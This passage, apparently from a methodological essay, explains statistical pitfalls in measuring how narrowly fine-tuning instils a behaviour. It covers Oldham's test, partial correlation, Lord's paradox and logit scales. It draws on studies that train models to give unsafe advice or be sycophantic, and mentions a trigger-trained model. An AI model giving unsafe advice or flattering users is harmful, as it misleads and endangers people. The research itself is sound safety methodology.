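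Fontanari and Santos give a real example using data from 111 blue tits, whose telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shorten with age. Birds with longer telomeres at first capture lost more, with a slope of 0.77. But with a reliability of 0.479, noise alone would produce a slope of 0.52, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.517 to 1.037 just includes that value. Blomqvist's correction estimates the true slope at 0.52, with an interval from −0.32 to 1.08. Donald Berry and colleagues proposed a third correction in 1984, which became popular in ecology. It requires no information about the error and gives a slope of −0.01. Fontanari and Santos reasonably consider it illogical to correct for noise without knowing how much there is.

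They also criticise tests that shuffle one set of measurements among the subjects. Shuffling tests the hypothesis that the two measurements are unrelated. In their setting, that hypothesis assumes a very strong treatment effect, because the treatment would have to erase all the initial differences. In a sweep, the same shuffle assumes that leakage is unrelated to the target rate. Developers would welcome that result, so it can hardly serve as the hypothesis that training was unselective.

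### Testing whether the two rates vary equally

P. D. Oldham's correction of 1962 needs no estimate of reliability. Instead of correlating the difference with one of the two measurements, one correlates it with their average:

r(T − L, (T + L)/2) = (σT² − σL²) / √(var(T − L) × var(T + L))

The covariance of T and L cancels out of the numerator because it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If the two measurements have equal variance, the correlation is zero however closely they are related. MRC CBU's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a statistics guide from a Cambridge research unit, demonstrates this with ten pairs of random numbers from distributions of equal variance. The difference correlated at 0.60 with the first number but at only 0.16 with the sum. The guide explains that testing Oldham's correlation against zero is the same as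 testing whether the two variances are equal.

For the invented sweep, the numerator is 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.0525, the variance of the difference is 0.0325 and the variance of the sum is 0.1125. Oldham's correlation is therefore 0.87, a little lower than the original 0.94, but a researcher with 20 or 30 runs would still call it overwhelming.

Yu-Kang Tu and colleagues proposed a different test in 2005. They kept the original correlation but replaced zero with the value it would have if the two variances were equal. Setting σT = σL in the coupling formula gives

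expected r(T, S) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The expected correlation is 0.71 when ρ is zero and 0.32 when ρ is 0.8, as in the sweep. To compare the observed and expected correlations, the researcher converts both with Fisher's z-transformation, which makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal. With 30 runs, the observed 0.94 lies about 7.5 standard errors above the expected 0.32.

*Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) extends the test to ratios and shows that the choice of null value can reverse the conclusion. In 47 gum lesions, the depth of the pocket before surgery correlated at 0.35 with the percentage reduction. Against a null value of zero, deeper pockets seemed to have improved proportionally more (p = 0.015). But the depths before and after surgery correlated at 0.21, which made the correct null value 0.63. Against that value, deeper pockets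 had improved proportionally less (p = 0.014).

For ratios, the null hypothesis is that the two measurements have equal coefficients of variation, not equal variances. This has an awkward consequence for selectivity. Suppose the mean target rate in the invented sweep is 0.5 and mean leakage is 0.2. Both coefficients of variation are then 0.5, so a researcher who defined selectivity as a ratio would find no relation to the target rate, while one who used the difference would find a very strong one in the same runs. (Tu's formula is an approximation for small coefficients of variation, but the contrast does not depend on it.)

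Both tests also assume that the two measurements have equal error variances. Lega and colleagues give this as a limitation, since a change in error between two occasions could pass for an effect. In medicine the assumption is often plausible because the same instrument takes both readings. Rates violate it almost automatically, because a rate near 0.5 is noisier than one near 0.05. For the 30 identical copies, Oldham's correlation is

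(0.0025 − 0.000475) / (0.0025 + 0.000475) = 0.68

which with 30 runs is significant at p < 0.001. The test of Tu and colleagues fails too, since 0.92 lies 3.6 standard errors above its null value of 0.71. Both corrections therefore find a strong effect in copies of a single model. One could repair this by subtracting the known sampling variance from each measured variance before comparing them, but that brings back the need for information about error that Oldham's method was supposed to avoid.

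### Whether Oldham and Blomqvist answer the same question

Statisticians have argued about which of the two older methods is better. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* compares them using simulated cohorts of 500 children whose body mass index rose between the ages of five and ten. Children who started heavier gained faster, with a true correlation of 0.6. Measurement reliability was 95% in one version and 50% in another, and each simulation ran 1,000 times.

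The simple correlation between first measurement and change was too low in every version. Oldham's correlation was slightly too high when the measurement error was small and too low when it was large. Blomqvist's method, given the correct error variance, and a model that used all six yearly measurements were both right on average in every version. Oldham's correlation was biased partly because it refers to a child's weight midway between the two measurements, not at the start.

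Tu and the biostatistician Mark Gilthorpe argued in 2007 that Blomqvist's method should not be ranked above Oldham's, because the two answer different questions. They also objected that Blomqvist's method corrects only for measurement error. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, which weakens the correlation between the readings before and after it, and they regarded this variation as another cause of regression to the mean.

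The objection seems wrong if the aim is to estimate the slope. The simulated children grew at different rates, and Blomqvist's method still gave the right slope when the researchers doubled that variation. Fontanari and Santos's algebra shows why. In their model, the bias of the uncorrected slope depends on the true slope and the reliability, but not on the variation in responses, which scatters the points around the line without changing its slope.

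But Tu and Gilthorpe were right that the two methods answer different questions. Blomqvist's estimates how much selectivity rises with the true target rate, and Oldham's tests whether one rate varies more than the other. Suppose that leakage in the invented sweep also varies for reasons unrelated to the target rate, which raises its standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.25 but leaves its slope on target rate at 0.32. Blomqvist's corrected slope stays at 0.67 points of selectivity per point of target rate, but Oldham's correlation drops from 0.87 to zero because target rate and leakage now have equal variances.

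### Models with repeated measurements

A multilevel model describes measurements that come in groups, such as several readings from each patient, by giving each group its own starting level and its own rate of change. With only two measurements per subject, these models do not avoid the dispute, because the correlation between level and change depends on how the two occasions are coded. Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean* that this correlation is Oldham's if the model codes the occasions as −0.5 and +0.5. If it codes them as 0 and 1, the coupling returns. Goldsmith and colleagues note that the correlation between intercept and slope would then be −0.71 for two unrelated measurements of equal variance, the same value that first raised the problem.

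*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* uses simulations to test more elaborate models, called latent change score models, which treat the true score and the true change as unobserved variables behind the measurements. Regressing change on the initial value in these models also produced spurious effects, and high reliability did not necessarily prevent them. Modelling the association as a covariance instead removed the risk.

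Genuine repetition helps, and a sweep can supply plenty of it because each run is tested on many prompts in each context. A multilevel model can use the individual answers as data, with one underlying target rate and one underlying leakage rate for each run, and estimate how these rates vary and covary across runs after allowing for sampling noise. The slope of leakage on true target rate follows directly from these estimates, without a separate value of R. This is in effect Blomqvist's correction in a single step, and the model can also allow for differences between seeds if the researcher has trained several models at each setting. A correlation between true T and true S would still have T in both variables.

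Beggs and colleagues warn that Oldham's method can mislead when a study selects participants by their first reading. They simulated a weight-loss programme that admitted only men with a body mass index of at least 30 and helped heavier and lighter men equally. Oldham's method still found a relation in every simulated sample, with a typical correlation of 0.38, because selecting men with a high first reading narrowed the initial spread and their later readings spread out again. When heavier men really did lose more weight, with a true correlation of −0.39, the method gave the wrong sign, at +0.13. Multilevel models with two measurements gave identical results. Comparing the participants with a control group selected in the same way brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the estimated effect size was still wrong.

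Fine-tuning researchers do something similar when they discard runs that failed to learn the target behaviour. If the target rates in the invented sweep followed a bell curve and a researcher kept only the runs with above-average rates, Oldham's correlation would fall from 0.87 to 0.68, but the slope of leakage on target rate would still be 0.32. The regression is safer here because a cut-off on target rate removes points from one end of a straight line without changing its slope.

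### Unequal variance by design

Oldham's null hypothesis makes sense in a clinic, where a doctor measures the same quantity twice and a uniform fall would leave the spread unchanged. But Fontanari and Santos show that it is unreliable there too, because if patients respond differently to treatment, the later variance will normally be larger even when the response is unrelated to the initial value.

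In a fine-tuning sweep, almost any training that works changes the target rate more than it changes leakage, so a test of equal variance will almost always reject the null hypothesis.

That rejection says nothing about whether any setting improved selectivity at a given target rate. Imagine a sweep in which leakage is exactly four tenths of the target rate in every run, whatever the learning rate, number of epochs or amount of data. All the runs lie on one line, and no setting gives less leakage than another at the same target rate. Yet Oldham's correlation is 1, the highest value it can take. Here is that sweep beside the other two examples:

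| Quantity | Identical copies | Invented sweep | Leakage always 0.4 × target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(T, S) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Null value of Tu and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Oldham's correlation | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Slope of leakage on target rate | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Both tests reject in all three columns, even though the runs in the first column do not differ and those in the last do not differ in any way that a developer could use to reduce leakage without also reducing the target behaviour.

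A failure to reject would be more informative. If target rate and leakage varied equally across a large and precisely measured sweep, the settings would be changing the behaviour about as much where it is unwanted as where it is wanted. This could happen with a badly learned trigger, such as the one in Sumit and colleagues' Qwen teachers, which refused almost as readily on the wrong strings as on the right one.

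The regression of leakage on target rate transfers much better. It does not put T on both sides or assume that the two rates should vary equally, and researchers can correct its slope for noise using information the evaluation already provides. The slope is also easier to interpret, because it is the extra leakage per point of target behaviour. A regression of selectivity would add nothing, as Chong and colleagues' algebra shows.

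But a single slope fitted to all the runs in a sweep would not show which learning rate leaked less. Two learning rates could give parallel lines, with one leaking 5 points more than the other at every target rate.

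## What partial correlation can show about a training knob

To find out whether one learning rate causes less leakage than another at the same target rate, a researcher has to include the learning rate in the analysis. The simplest way is to correlate the learning rate (K) with selectivity (S). This avoids mathematical coupling, at least formally, because K is not part of S. K and S also share no measurement error, because the experimenter sets K and knows it exactly.

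But S still contains the target rate, and most knobs change the target rate. Because S = T − L,

cov(K, S) = cov(K, T) − cov(K, L)

A knob's effect on selectivity is its effect on the target rate minus its effect on leakage, so a knob that only strengthens learning can still correlate positively with selectivity.

Suppose that in the invented sweep K correlates at 0.9 with the target rate and at 0.72 with leakage. The standard deviations are still 0.25 for T, 0.10 for L and 0.18 for S, so

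r(K, S) = (0.9 × 0.25 − 0.72 × 0.10) / 0.18 = 0.85

When the knob K is one standard deviation higher, the target rate is on average 22.5 points higher, leakage 7.2 points higher and selectivity 15.3 points higher. Leakage in this sweep rises by 0.32 points for each point of target rate, so the difference in target rate alone predicts the full 7.2-point difference in leakage (0.32 × 22.5 = 7.2).

### Holding the target rate fixed

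Partial correlation makes this comparison for a whole sweep. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts K from the target rate and another that predicts leakage from the target rate, then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. The same result comes from the three ordinary correlations:

r(K, L | T) = (r(K, L) − r(K, T) × r(T, L)) / √((1 − r(K, T)²)(1 − r(T, L)²))

In the example, r(T, L) is 0.8, so the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. The knob therefore has no linear relation to leakage once the target rate is fixed.

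One might expect selectivity to add something here, but it cannot. If the line fitted to leakage is a + bT, the line fitted to selectivity is T − a − bT, and a run's residual in selectivity is

(T − L) − (T − a − bT) = −(L − a − bT)

This is the run's leakage residual with the sign reversed. It follows that

r(K, S | T) = −r(K, L | T)

The identity is exact in any set of runs, even when the data are noisy or curved, as long as S is calculated from the same measurement of T that is held fixed. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* gives the equivalent rule for regression, which is that a predictor has the same coefficient whether the outcome is the second score or the change, provided the model includes the first score. A researcher who adjusts for the target rate can therefore ignore S and analyse leakage.

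The raw correlation with selectivity is a poor guide to the partial one. Here is the example again with different correlations between knob and leakage and everything else unchanged:

| r(K, L) | r(K, S) | r(K, S given T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.69 |

All three knobs correlate strongly with selectivity. At a fixed target rate, the first correlates negatively with leakage, the second does not correlate with it, and the third correlates positively.

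### Adjusting for a result of training

Many statisticians would be uneasy about this procedure because the knob affects the target rate. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends against controlling for anything determined after the treatment when estimating causal effects, though it allows exceptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same rule of thumb and cites a 1957 statement of it.

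One reason for the rule is that adjustment removes part of the effect. In the example, the knob's total effect on leakage is 7.2 points per standard deviation. All of it comes through stronger learning, so the direct effect is zero. *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* points out that an analysis does not give the total effect if it adjusts for a variable on the path from cause to outcome. A developer about to train for longer needs the total effect, since nothing will hold the target rate fixed in the released model. But a claim that longer training is more *selective* is about the direct effect, so the analysis should remove the rest.

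The other, more troubling reason is that adjustment can also create an effect. If a treatment keeps weak patients alive, the treated survivors will include more weak patients than the untreated survivors, so comparing only survivors will make the treatment look worse than it is. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the selection happens afterwards. Similarly, in a sweep, a one-epoch run that reaches the same target rate as a three-epoch run probably had some other advantage, which may itself affect leakage.

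Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, derives the size of this bias for linear models. With a single control variable, the error in the knob's coefficient equals the error in the control variable's slope times the knob's effect on the control variable, with the sign reversed.

Suppose each extra epoch raises the target rate by 10 points and has no direct effect on leakage, which rises by 0.2 points for each point of target rate. The runs also differ in how varied their training examples are, and more varied examples raise both rates. Among runs with the same number of epochs, this raises the fitted slope of leakage on target rate from 0.2 to 0.4. The coefficient on epochs should be zero, but the error in the slope makes it −0.2 × 10 = −2. Each extra epoch therefore appears to cut leakage by 2 points at a given target rate, but leakage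 is lower because the longer-trained runs reached that rate with less varied examples.

Fine-tuning researchers have a good reply to this that doctors often lack, because they chose the training data and can add its variety to the regression or hold it constant. But the example shows that a partial correlation depends on what else varied in the sweep. The knob's coefficient is its effect on leakage minus the product of its effect on the target rate and the slope of leakage on target rate *among runs with the same K*. The coefficient is zero when the knob moves runs along the same line as the other sources of variation do. Two sweeps of the same learning rates could therefore give different coefficients if one also varied the amount of data and the other varied the adapter rank.

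Treating the target rate as a cause of leakage is also a simplification, since giving unsafe medical answers does not make a model give unsafe answers about carpentry. More plausibly, both rates depend on how strongly the model has learned some general tendency, and the target rate measures that strength. Shimokawa shows that controlling for a consequence of an intermediate variable can produce bias by the same mechanism. The adjustment works well only if the target rate is an accurate measure.

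### Noise in the target rate

Chance error in the target rate makes the adjustment too weak. Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, calculated the consequences for a continuous predictor, which most knobs are. They imagined children who take an arithmetic test before and after training, and a researcher who asks whether some other property of the children predicts improvement. No child's ability changes in their model, but the property still appears to have an effect when the researcher adjusts for the first score. The size of this apparent effect is the slope of ability on the property times the share of the variance in first scores that is due to error. With a slope of 0.4 and an error share of one half, the average estimate in 1,000 simulated datasets was 0.20, and more than 98% of the estimates were above zero.

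The error share in this formula is a share of the variance among children with the same value of the property. Eriksson and Häggström's equations use it this way, although their text describes it as a share of total variance. In a sweep the difference is large. If the correlations in the example hold for the true rates, testing on 100 prompts adds an error variance of 0.0025, about 4% of the total variance in measured target rates. But K accounts for 81% of the variance in true target rates, so among runs with the same K the error share is about 17%. The knob then appears to add 7.2 × 0.17, or about 1.3 points of leakage per standard deviation at a fixed target rate, although its direct effect is zero. With only 20 prompts it appears to add 3.7 points.

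This bias counts against a knob that strengthens learning, whereas the raw correlation with selectivity counts in its favour.

The same arithmetic explains why even a reliability of 0.81 did not prevent spurious effects in the simulations in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*. When a predictor is closely related to the true score, people with the same predictor value have nearly the same true score, so even a small measurement error makes up much of the remaining variance in their measured scores. Likewise, when a knob tightly controls the target rate, runs at the same setting have nearly the same true rate, and much of the remaining variance in their measured rates is error.

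Those simulations don't show that researchers should leave the target rate out, because the true effects in them were all zero. In *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors*, Sjölander, Gabriel and Ciocănea-Teodorescu (2023) object to blanket advice against adjustment. They derived the bias of both analyses and found that adjusting for a noisy score can come closer to the adjusted association than not adjusting. When their algebra is applied to a sweep with independent errors, adjustment has the smaller bias whenever leakage rises by less than half a point for each point of target rate, no matter how noisy the target rate is. In the example, the knob's direct effect on selectivity is zero, and the estimate from 100 prompts is −1.3 points with adjustment and 15.3 without it.

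Splitting the prompts, which removed the shared error from r(T, S), is a mistake here. If the researcher controls for a target rate measured on one half of the prompts and calculates S from the other half, the two measurements of T no longer cancel and part of the coupling returns. In the example, the knob would appear to add about 4.5 points of selectivity per standard deviation. This is another reason to use leakage as the outcome.

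*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* also suggests checking a result by running the analysis backwards in time. A real effect should change sign, but the spurious effects in the simulations did not. A sweep has no time order to reverse, but a researcher can swap which of the two rates is the outcome and which is the covariate. A knob that improves selectivity should be associated with less leakage at the same target rate and with a higher target rate at the same leakage.

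The first knob in the table above passes, with partial correlations of −0.84 with leakage at a fixed target rate and 0.96 with target behaviour at fixed leakage. For the third knob, both partial correlations are 0.69, so higher settings go with more leakage at the same target rate but also with more target behaviour at the same leakage. That pattern would arise if the knob simply tracked the strength of learning better than either rate does, so the −0.69 in the table is weak evidence that the knob harms selectivity. For the second knob, the partial correlations are 0 with leakage and 0.78 with target behaviour. A researcher who held leakage fixed instead of the target rate would have reported a strong gain in selectivity, even though this knob makes no difference to leakage at a given target rate.

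### Lord's paradox

The choice between comparing raw differences and adjusting for one of the scores is much older than fine-tuning. In 1967 Frederic Lord described a university that weighs its students in September and again in June. Two statisticians analyse the weights, and both calculate correctly. The first finds that neither the men's nor the women's average weight changed, and concludes that the two sexes responded alike to the year's diet. The second compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men weigh more in June.

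A sweep can produce the same conflict. Suppose one learning rate gives an average target rate of 40% and leakage of 10%, while a higher one gives 70% and 40%. Selectivity is 0.30 at both, so the first statistician would see no difference. But if leakage rises by 0.32 points for each point of target rate within each setting, then at a target rate of 55%, leakage is about 15% with the lower learning rate and 35% with the higher one.

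Statisticians often resolve the paradox by saying that the two analyses address different questions. Sjölander and colleagues take this view even when the aim is only prediction. For example, the best predictor of who will benefit most from a therapy may depend on whether the clinic already knows each patient's initial score. They also cite a review of change-score studies in leading psychology journals, in which 77% had adjusted for the initial score and 23% had not.

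Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) dispute this answer in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*. They argue that both statisticians want the effect of sex on the part of June weight that September weight had not already determined, and that their methods are usually biased in opposite directions. In their simulation, the true effect was 6.0 kg, but comparing change scores gave an estimate of 0.0 kg. Adjusting for September weight gave 6.0 kg when that weight was measured without error, 7.8 kg when it was measured with error, and 7.0 kg when they averaged two September measurements. They then added physical activity, which depended on sex and affected both weights. Adjusting for September weight now gave only 2.4 kg even without measurement error, and recovering the true effect required a method that modelled activity explicitly.

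For a sweep, the "different questions" view seems right about choosing a model but wrong about the usual claim. A developer who cares only about the size of the gap has no reason to prefer either learning rate in the example. But equal selectivity does not show that the higher rate leaks no more *for the same amount of target behaviour*, even though it answers the developer's question.

A sweep is an experiment, but that offers less protection than one might hope. Tennant and colleagues note that the two analyses converge in a randomised trial, because random assignment leaves the treatment unrelated to the baseline score. In a sweep, the target rate is measured after training, so even a knob set at random will be related to it.

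### Curves, gaps and small sweeps

Partial correlation removes only the straight-line relation between target rate and leakage. Suppose three learning rates give target rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, and leakage is always half the square of the target rate: 2%, 12.5% and 32%. Every run lies on one curve, so the learning rate makes no difference beyond its effect on the target rate. But the best straight line passes 3 points above the middle setting and 1.5 points below the other two, which makes the middle learning rate look more selective than the others. Adding a squared term would fix this example, but the right curve is seldom so obvious in real data.

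The relation between K and the target rate may also be curved. Learning rates often differ by factors of ten, so their logarithms then make more sense than the raw values. Some knobs, such as which layers to train, have no natural numerical order, so a researcher who varies them has to compare groups of runs.

Gaps in the data are harder to repair. If every run at the low setting has a target rate below 40% and every run at the high setting has one above 60%, no runs at different settings have similar target rates to compare, and the software fills the gap by extending the fitted line. Tennant and colleagues warn that such estimates depend heavily on the model, and they recommend restricting the analysis to the range where the groups overlap.

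Even with some overlap, there may be little information. In the example only 19% of the variance in K remains after adjustment for the target rate, which makes the sampling variance of the knob's coefficient about five times what it would be if K and T were unrelated. A partial correlation of zero from 30 independent runs has a 95% interval of roughly −0.37 to 0.37, and from 12 runs it is −0.60 to 0.60. It would be rash to conclude from 12 runs that a knob has no effect on selectivity. A better design would vary something else, such as the amount of data, within each setting of the knob, so that each setting produces a wide range of target rates. (The bias from the previous examples would still need attention if that second knob had its own effect on leakage.)

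### Matching runs and plotting them

A matched-target comparison measures how much each setting leaks at the same target rate, such as 60%. The researcher compares the leakage of runs at or near 60% under each setting, or interpolates between neighbouring runs. The result is in percentage points and does not assume a linear relationship between leakage and target rate over the whole sweep. Selectivity is again redundant, since two runs with the same target rate differ in S by exactly as much as they differ in leakage.

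When runs are matched after the fact, their true rates tend to lie closer to their own setting's average than their measured rates do, because of regression to the mean. In the example of the two learning rates, with averages of 40% and 70%, suppose one run from each scored 55% on 100 prompts. If the spread of true rates within each setting is about 11 points, the first run's true rate is likely to be nearer 52% and the second's nearer 58%. At 0.32 points of leakage per point of target rate, that mismatch creates a false difference in leakage of almost 2 points. To reduce this problem, the researcher can test the chosen runs again on fresh prompts and discard the pairs that no longer match.

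Researchers can also match models by design if they save copies during training and compare the settings at the point where each reaches the chosen target rate. The models will then differ in how long they trained, and a fair report would give those times. The finding would be about a learning rate combined with a stopping rule, which is probably close to how a developer would use the learning rate in practice.

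Dymkiewicz and colleagues matched almost all their methods on training budget, counted in examples processed, and let retention of the desired trait vary. On average, their stratified method retained more of the desired trait than ordinary inoculation and leaked less, even when they repeated the clean examples equally often under both. This result can be interpreted without adjustment, because if leakage tends to rise with retention, matching the methods on retention should only widen the gap in leakage. When a method retains more and also leaks more, matching on budget isn't enough to tell whether it is more selective.

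Their experiments also show how matching one quantity can create a mismatch in another. A baseline trained only on the small clean subset had a twentieth of the training budget, so they trained it for longer to match the full budget. Retention improved, but response quality fell so far that in some setups many answers failed the validity filter.

Plotting leakage against target rate, with a different colour for each setting, shows whether the knob moves runs along a shared line or onto a different one. The plot also shows curves, gaps and single runs that dominate a correlation. A partial correlation reduces all this to one number and can miss a real difference. Suppose leakage is 0.10 + 0.1T at one setting and 0.4T − 0.05 at another, where T is the target rate, and both settings have target rates spread evenly around 50%. The lines cross at 50%, so the partial correlation is zero. But the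 second setting leaks less than the first at a target rate of 30% (7% against 13%) and more at 70% (23% against 17%).

The benefit of training only the last three layers in Mukherjee and colleagues' sweep depended on the target rate in this way, so an average over all target rates would have understated it at the high rates where it mattered. A matched comparison at a high target rate would find the benefit, but one at a low rate might miss it.

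Whether two settings fall on the same line can also depend on the scale of the axes. On a linear scale, a rise in leakage from 1% to 3% looks small beside a rise from 40% to 50%, although the first rise triples the leakage rate.

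## Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

The odds of a bad answer triple when leakage rises from 1% to 3%, but a rise from 40% to 50% multiplies them by only 1.5. Measuring changes in odds rather than percentage points can therefore change whether a training knob looks selective, especially when rates are close to 0 or 1.

### Logits and probits

The logit of a rate p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

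logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 50% has a logit of 0. Rates of 73%, 95% and 99.3% have logits of about 1, 3 and 5, and rates of 27%, 5% and 0.7% have logits of about -1, -3 and -5. A rise from 1% to 3% is 1.1 logits, while a rise from 40% to 50% is only 0.4.

The probit scale comes from supposing that a fine-tuned model has some general tendency to give unsafe advice, that each prompt adds normally distributed variation, and that an answer is unsafe whenever the total crosses a threshold. The probit of the rate, written Φ⁻¹(p), is how far the general tendency lies above the threshold, in standard deviations of that variation. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%. Between 2% and 98%, the logit of a rate is 1.6 to 1.9 times its probit, so points on a straight line on one scale usually lie close to a straight line on the other.

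Logit and probit scales stretch differences near 0 and 1, which also stretches the noise there. With 100 answers, the standard error of a measured rate is about 0.13 probits when the true rate is 50% and about 0.37 when it is 1%. A measured rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit or probit, so the researcher has to adjust it slightly before transforming it.

### A constant gap

Suppose each step of training adds 2 logits to the behaviour in both contexts, and the target context is always 3 logits ahead. The odds of the behaviour are about 20 times as high in the target context, however long training lasts.

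| Step | Target rate (T) | Leakage (L) | T − L | T / L | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 3 |

Selectivity rises from 0.25 to 0.61 and then falls sharply. Between the first two steps, adding 2 logits raises the target rate by 46 points but leakage by only 10, because leakage is near its floor. By the last step, the target rate has reached its ceiling and only leakage can still rise.

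The correlation between target rate and selectivity is 0.71 across the first three steps, −0.83 across the last three and 0.03 across all four. Researchers would conclude that stronger learning helps selectivity if they trained lightly, and that it harms selectivity if they trained heavily. With a constant gap in logits, selectivity always peaks where the two rates are equally far from one half, here at T = 0.82 and L = 0.18. It is therefore unsurprising that a moderate amount of training gives the best selectivity score.

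Switching to logits solves the problem only if the measured rates can reach 0 and 1. The imperfect judge described earlier can't, on average, give a rate below 5% or above 90%. If it scored these four steps, the measured gaps would be 1.7, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.8 logits. The gap would again seem to widen and then narrow, this time because of the judge. The researcher would need to correct the rates for the judge's errors before converting them to logits.

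### Conclusions that depend on the scale

A claim that three epochs are more selective than one is a claim about an interaction, in which the effect of the epochs depends on the context. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) warned psychologists about such interactions in response probabilities. Researchers usually care about an underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory, and Loftus argued that their conclusions mean little until they specify how that quantity relates to the probability. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) found that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of the warning.

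An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the scale makes it disappear. In the earlier invented example, training for three epochs instead of one raises the target rate T from 40% to 70% and leakage L from 10% to 25%. The difference T − L grows from 0.30 to 0.45, so the longer training looks more selective, but the ratio T/L falls from 4 to 2.8, which makes it look less selective. The ratio of the odds rises only slightly, from 6 to 7.

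This ambiguity arises whenever both rates rise and the target rate exceeds leakage in both runs. Some increasing transformation will then make the rise in the target rate look larger, and another will make the rise in leakage look larger. No increasing transformation can change which run looks more selective if the target rate rises while leakage falls, or if one of the two stays the same. Matched-target comparisons therefore have a further advantage, because the run with less leakage is more selective on every scale.

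### When the raw rate matters

Percentages are a legitimate scale for measuring effects, not a distortion of a true logit scale. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company that tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for remote workers in logits (1.46 against 0.59) and as a relative reduction (76% against 30%), but larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4).

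A company that wants to keep as many employees as possible should mentor the workers on site. If it expects their unusually high quitting rate to be temporary, Rohrer and Arslan recommend looking at the logits instead, because logits are a better guide to what mentoring will do under other conditions. They note that psychologists tend to interpret logit coefficients while sociologists and economists prefer probabilities, mostly out of disciplinary habit. They advise stating the assumption and reporting the result on more than one scale.

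For the people who use a fine-tuned model, the number of bad answers matters, so a change in leakage is better measured in percentage points than in logits. If a model receives a million requests outside the target context, a rise in leakage from 1% to 3% means 20,000 more bad answers. A rise from 40% to 50% means 100,000 more, even though it is smaller in logits.

But even for this purpose, T − L is often the wrong summary, because it gives leaked responses and target responses equal weight. A developer who thinks a leaked response is ten times as bad as a target response is good would choose step 1 in the table above, where selectivity is only 0.25, over step 2, where it is 0.61. The developer can make that choice from the raw rates, but not from their difference alone. For a claim about what a model has *learned*, as opposed to what it will do in a particular deployment, a transformed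 scale seems more suitable, provided there is evidence that the transformation fits.

### Effective robustness in image classifiers

The best evidence of this kind first came from image classification. A classifier usually does worse on photographs collected differently from its training data, and researchers used to call a technique robust if it improved accuracy on these new photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, objected that a classifier that is better overall will do better on both the standard test and the new photographs. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

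That loss is a difference score that contains the standard accuracy, so it would not have been a safe measure either. Taori and colleagues instead plotted the two accuracies of 78 ordinary models on logit axes and fitted a line to predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. They defined effective robustness as a model's actual shifted accuracy minus the predicted one. They tested 204 models, and most of those with special robustness training had little or no effective robustness on natural photographs. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small. Three of the best models gained 1.1 to 2.1 points, and one model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

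They added a second requirement, relative robustness, because a technique can put a model above the line while making it worse on both tests. For example, on one set of video frames, the accuracy of models trained to resist deliberately altered images was on average 6.7 points above the line but 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of model without this training. A fine-tuning method can fail in the same way if it leaks little for its target rate but barely teaches the target behaviour.

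Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this work to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of image data. They used probits, reasoning that a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line for only part of its range, and found that the trends were much more precise on probit or logit axes than on raw ones. When they varied model size, regularisation (penalties and other restraints on learning), training length or the amount of data, the models moved along a line that accounted for 99% of the variance in each case (R² = 0.99).

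Some datasets had no such line. Tumour-tissue classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. For wildlife photographs, models pretrained on a large general image collection followed a different line from those that were not.

### The transfer line in language models

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether unwanted behaviour in language models follows lines of the same kind. A transfer line, as the term is used here, is the relation between leakage and target rate across a set of runs:

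Φ⁻¹(L) = α + β Φ⁻¹(T)

The intercept α sets the height of the line, and the slope β sets how fast leakage rises with the target rate when both are measured in probits. A slope below 1 can mean that training changes the model's tendency less outside the training subject than within it, or that prompts outside the subject vary more in how easily they draw out the behaviour. The two rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

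Their five models were two sizes of Qwen, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the others. They trained the models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured unsafe answers on those subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social problems. In separate runs, they trained the models to be sycophantic (to agree with whatever a user believed) on legal or medical questions, and tested them on those subjects and on finance, security and sports.

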